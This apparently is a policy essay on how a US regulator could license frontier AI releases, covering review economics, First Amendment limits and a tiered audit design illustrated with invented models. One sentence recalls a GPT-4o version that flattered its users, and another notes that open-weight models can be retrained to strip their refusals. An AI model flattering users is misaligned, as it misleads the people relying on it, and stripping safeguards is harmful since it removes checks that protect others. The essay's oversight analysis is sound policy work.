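Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a review would catch the problem 30% of the time. The review is worth $30 million if nobody could prevent any of the harm after launch, but only $3 million if the developer could prevent 90% of it by acting quickly. A review that costs $10 million, including the cost of delay, would make sense only in the first case.

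So the case against a gate is strongest when r is high, as with a hosted coding assistant that sometimes deletes files. But hosting alone doesn't make r high, because someone who has already copied instructions for a biological weapon keeps them after the developer switches the model off.

### What US law requires of a licence

In the United States, courts could also strike down a licensing law. If the First Amendment protects a model as speech, a rule against releasing it without permission is a prior restraint (a restriction on speech before it occurs), and courts are very suspicious of those.

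Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment applies. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argue that nobody writes or can read a model's weights, so the weights rarely express anyone's ideas, and that a model's answers are generally not the speech of its developer or its user. They conclude that a law restricting release because of what a model can do should survive a First Amendment challenge. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues the opposite, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court extended protection for editorial judgment to social media companies' decisions about users' posts. Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting courts to leave weights unprotected but to protect much of what people write with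 a model's help.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime, whichever side is right. That seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after developers and officials had spent years building it.

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They say a scheme can do without these if it is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates when, where or how people speak regardless of what they say. But *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, the 2002 case they cite, still required standards clear enough for a court to review. Testing whether a model gives instructions for making weapons also involves judging the content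 of its answers, so a regulator can't count on the exception for content-neutral schemes.

| Safeguard | Informal requests and a classified test | Individual approval by statute | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Missing | Possible, but "safe" alone is too vague | Built in |
| Prompt decision | No limit on how long officials can ask a developer to wait | Needs a deadline and a rule for missed deadlines | No decision needed before launch |
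| Access to a court | Difficult, as there may be no formal decision to challenge | Appeal against a refusal | Challenge to the criteria or to a suspension |
| Burden on the government | The developer has to negotiate | Conflicts with a rule that developers prove safety | The government shows that a model missed a limit |

The last safeguard conflicts with drug-style approval. The FDA's system works because the company has to prove its case, and uncertainty counts against the product. If courts put the burden of proof on the government, uncertainty favours the developer. Published limits reduce the conflict, because the government would have to defend a limit only once and could then refuse any model that exceeded it.

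Secret tests are probably acceptable if only the questions are secret, as in an exam where candidates know the syllabus and the pass mark. Under Order 14409, developers know roughly what the test covers but not the pass mark, and passing doesn't entitle them to anything. A lawful version would publish the hazards tested, the scoring method and the pass mark. It would also show a developer that failed enough of the result to contest it, and a judge enough to review it.

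If judges accept that the law restricts speech because of its content, the government needs a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think preventing biological attacks would count as a compelling reason more easily than preventing loss of control over AI. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A narrow list of hazards is therefore easier to defend than a general power to refuse models that worry officials.

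Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 courts stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its statute. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* adds that the government must define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. Under generic standards, if the law entitles any model that meets the criteria to go on sale, the government will probably owe the developer a fair hearing before, or soon after, it takes the model off the market.

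### A mixed design

None of the three positions handles frequent releases well alone. Reviewing every model creates a long queue, published criteria miss new dangers, and acting only after release comes too late for irreversible harm. But the need for review varies between releases, because most of them do roughly what earlier models already could. A regulator could spend its time on the exceptions:

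1. **Set the levels.** The regulator publishes limits for each hazard, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. The limits divide models into capability levels, and the regulator spaces them closely enough that a model can't become much more dangerous without crossing one. Outsiders run the tests, with fresh questions and the strongest setup.
2. **Review the first models at a new level.** A model that crosses a limit for the first time gets an individual review, as does every model that follows it until criteria for that level are ready. Reviewers start during training and must decide within 60 days of its end. If they miss the deadline, the developer may sell hosted access to vetted customers only.
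3. **Publish criteria for the level.** The regulator uses what it has learned to set requirements for safeguards, security and monitoring. Later models within the level launch after their developers file the test results.
4. **Audit at random.** The regulator picks one in ten of these later releases for a full review after launch.
5. **Let the criteria expire.** They lapse after six months unless the regulator renews them. Models already on sale can stay, but new ones need individual review.
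6. **Keep a power to suspend.** The regulator can stop a hosted model at once if it gives written reasons, and a court hears the developer within days.

Most of these parts have precedents. King proposes that the FRONTIER Act treat any model that scores high on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department as a "frontier model", however little compute went into it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the benchmark in Order 14409 as a base on which Congress could build mandatory review. Biber and Ruhl recommend intermediate permits for activities that are neither uniform nor wholly different, and the EU's code of practice already has lighter requirements for a model that resembles one that has had a full assessment. The repeated readings in the Gujarat experiment inspired the random audits, and the expiry date is based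 on general permits under the Clean Water Act. The July FRONTIER text and the SAFE AI Act both contain emergency powers.

The combination is a synthesis. None of the people or organisations above has endorsed it, or the levels shared by all developers, the one-in-ten audit rate, the six-month life or the fallback to vetted customers. A regulator would need experience to set these numbers properly.

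The design cuts the workload considerably. The broad count is 44 releases a year. If models reach two new levels a year, and three developers reach each level before its criteria are ready, six models need individual review. The other 38 launch under the criteria, and about four of them get an audit. The office would therefore do about ten full examinations a year, and it can do 12.

In the earlier queueing model, ten submissions a year meant an average of half a year per decision. But nobody has to wait for an audit, because the AI model is already on sale. If reviewers put audits aside whenever a new submission arrives, the six reviews take an average of 1/(12 − 6) of a year, or two months. Reviewers need spare time to keep queues short, and they can spend that time on audits. About 37% of reviews would still take longer than two months in this queueing model, so the reviewers need the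 head start during training.

A developer that hid a fault in each of 12 releases would have a 28% chance (0.9^12) of escaping every audit. The audits also let the regulator estimate how many harmful models pass its criteria, which it can't learn from the criteria alone.

With 38 eligible releases a year, each set of criteria would cover about 19 before it expired. In the invented example at the start, a standard paid for itself after 8 releases if it added no errors, and after 20 if it added $1.5 million of expected loss per release. The design is therefore clearly cheaper than individual review only if the criteria catch problems nearly as well, or if renewing them costs much less than writing them.

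### Four releases

**A new top model.** Larch trains Heron 3, and a late checkpoint crosses the hacking limit. Reviewers are already at work, so they finish testing the safeguards five weeks after training ends. A competitor completes a similar model the same month and also needs a review, because the regulator hasn't yet written criteria for the new level. A small office would struggle to review two large submissions at once, so one of the developers may have to start by serving only vetted customers.

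Approval wouldn't guarantee that the safeguards hold, as the dispute over Fable showed. The Commerce Department could still have suspended Fable under this design, but it would have had to describe the fault in writing. Cato says the government relied on verbal evidence.

Each month, Larch retrains Heron 3 to make it better at spreadsheets, runs the hazard tests, files the results and launches the update the same day. Because the hazard limits stay fixed, a long series of small gains eventually pushes the model over one and triggers a review. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users would probably have passed, since flattery wasn't among the hazards. OpenAI withdrew it within days, which is a reasonable way to handle a reversible fault.

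A small company releases Wren, which matches Heron 3 on every test at a tenth of the price. A compute threshold might miss Wren, but here the company has to meet the same criteria as Larch, including those for security and monitoring.

Wren's low price matters because it lets an attacker make more attempts. Suppose each attempt to break into a certain network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success with either model. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts with Heron 3 has a 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, chance of succeeding at least once. The same money buys 1,000 attempts with Wren, which raises the chance to 63%. The regulator should therefore give each model the same dollar budget in the hazard tests. On that measure, Wren may be at a higher level than Heron 3 and need its own review.

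Larch wants to publish Heron's weights, after which it could no longer repair or withdraw the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic responded to the export controls of June 12 by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for customers worldwide, because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Nobody could have done this if the models' weights had been published.

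Three parts of the design don't work here. An audit can find a fault but can't remove it, an expiry date doesn't reach copies on other people's computers, and a suspension only stops new downloads from the developer. In the formula above, r is close to zero, so the review before release has to catch the faults.

The lowest limit must exempt the great majority of open models, because there are far too many to examine. The repository Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to *Beyond the Binary (2026)*. Above that limit, every open-weight release would need individual review, even if a hosted model at the same level could use the published criteria. Because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, reviewers would do the same and then measure what the model can do.

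The reviewers would also have to allow for tools that don't exist yet. If the limit on a hacking test is 50, and better tools could later raise a model's score by 40%, Heron should score below 50/1.4, or about 36, before Larch publishes the model. Larch could sell hosted access for six months first, so that the reviewers could study real misuse before deciding.

Many companies would oppose case-by-case review of open models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed a letter against "premature restrictions on open models", warning that these would stifle competition and drive innovation overseas, according to ComplexDiscovery. Reviewing each model separately is milder than a blanket ban, and an article in Just Security recommends a model-by-model approach over export controls on all open models. However, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation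 Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the government only limited ways to regulate open-weight models.

Enforcement is harder still. Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews can't be enforced unless governments also ban the open models that fail them. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's reply that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so a US ban would stop only people who obey the law. Peng is right about copies of published weights, but a rule that applies before the first upload can still bind an American company with offices and assets to lose.

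American rules of this kind don't bind laboratories in China. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a foreign laboratory will publish an equally capable model in five months, refusing to approve Larch's model delays public access to that capability by five months. The delay can be worthwhile if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model could find. If they don't, the main effect of the refusal is that Larch loses its customers.

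### Where the design breaks

The levels depend on hazards that someone has thought to measure. A model could stay below every limit and still be the first with a dangerous new skill. It would launch under the published criteria, with a nine-in-ten chance of no audit. Raising the audit rate to one in three would help, but audits would then require about 13 examinations a year, more than the office's whole capacity. Users and developers who report incidents and near misses might reveal such a skill sooner, though only after people had begun to use the model.

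The design also doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. Larch could run its own research with a model above every limit, and the regulator would first see it when Larch wanted to sell access. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs should need approval, because someone could steal or imitate a model that its developer never deploys. The regulator would then at least know that Larch's model exists. The SAFE AI Act would go further and require tests before internal use. Covering internal models would mean more reviews, perhaps many more, since developers train many models they never release.

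Six months may be too short to replace the criteria under US procedure. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days for a proposed rule, public comment for 30 to 60 days, and another review of up to 90 days for the final version. Together these can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The criteria would expire before their replacements were ready, and every new model would again need individual review. Congress could exempt the criteria from White House review and public comment, or set the procedure in law and let the regulator update the tests within it. But less consultation makes it easier to miss mistakes and easier for a developer to persuade a judge that a limit is arbitrary.

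Political pressure could still lead an official to suspend a disfavoured company's model on a thin pretext. Requiring written reasons and a quick hearing makes that riskier for the official, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and the evidence may be classified. Even if Larch won after three weeks, its customers might already have moved to a competitor.
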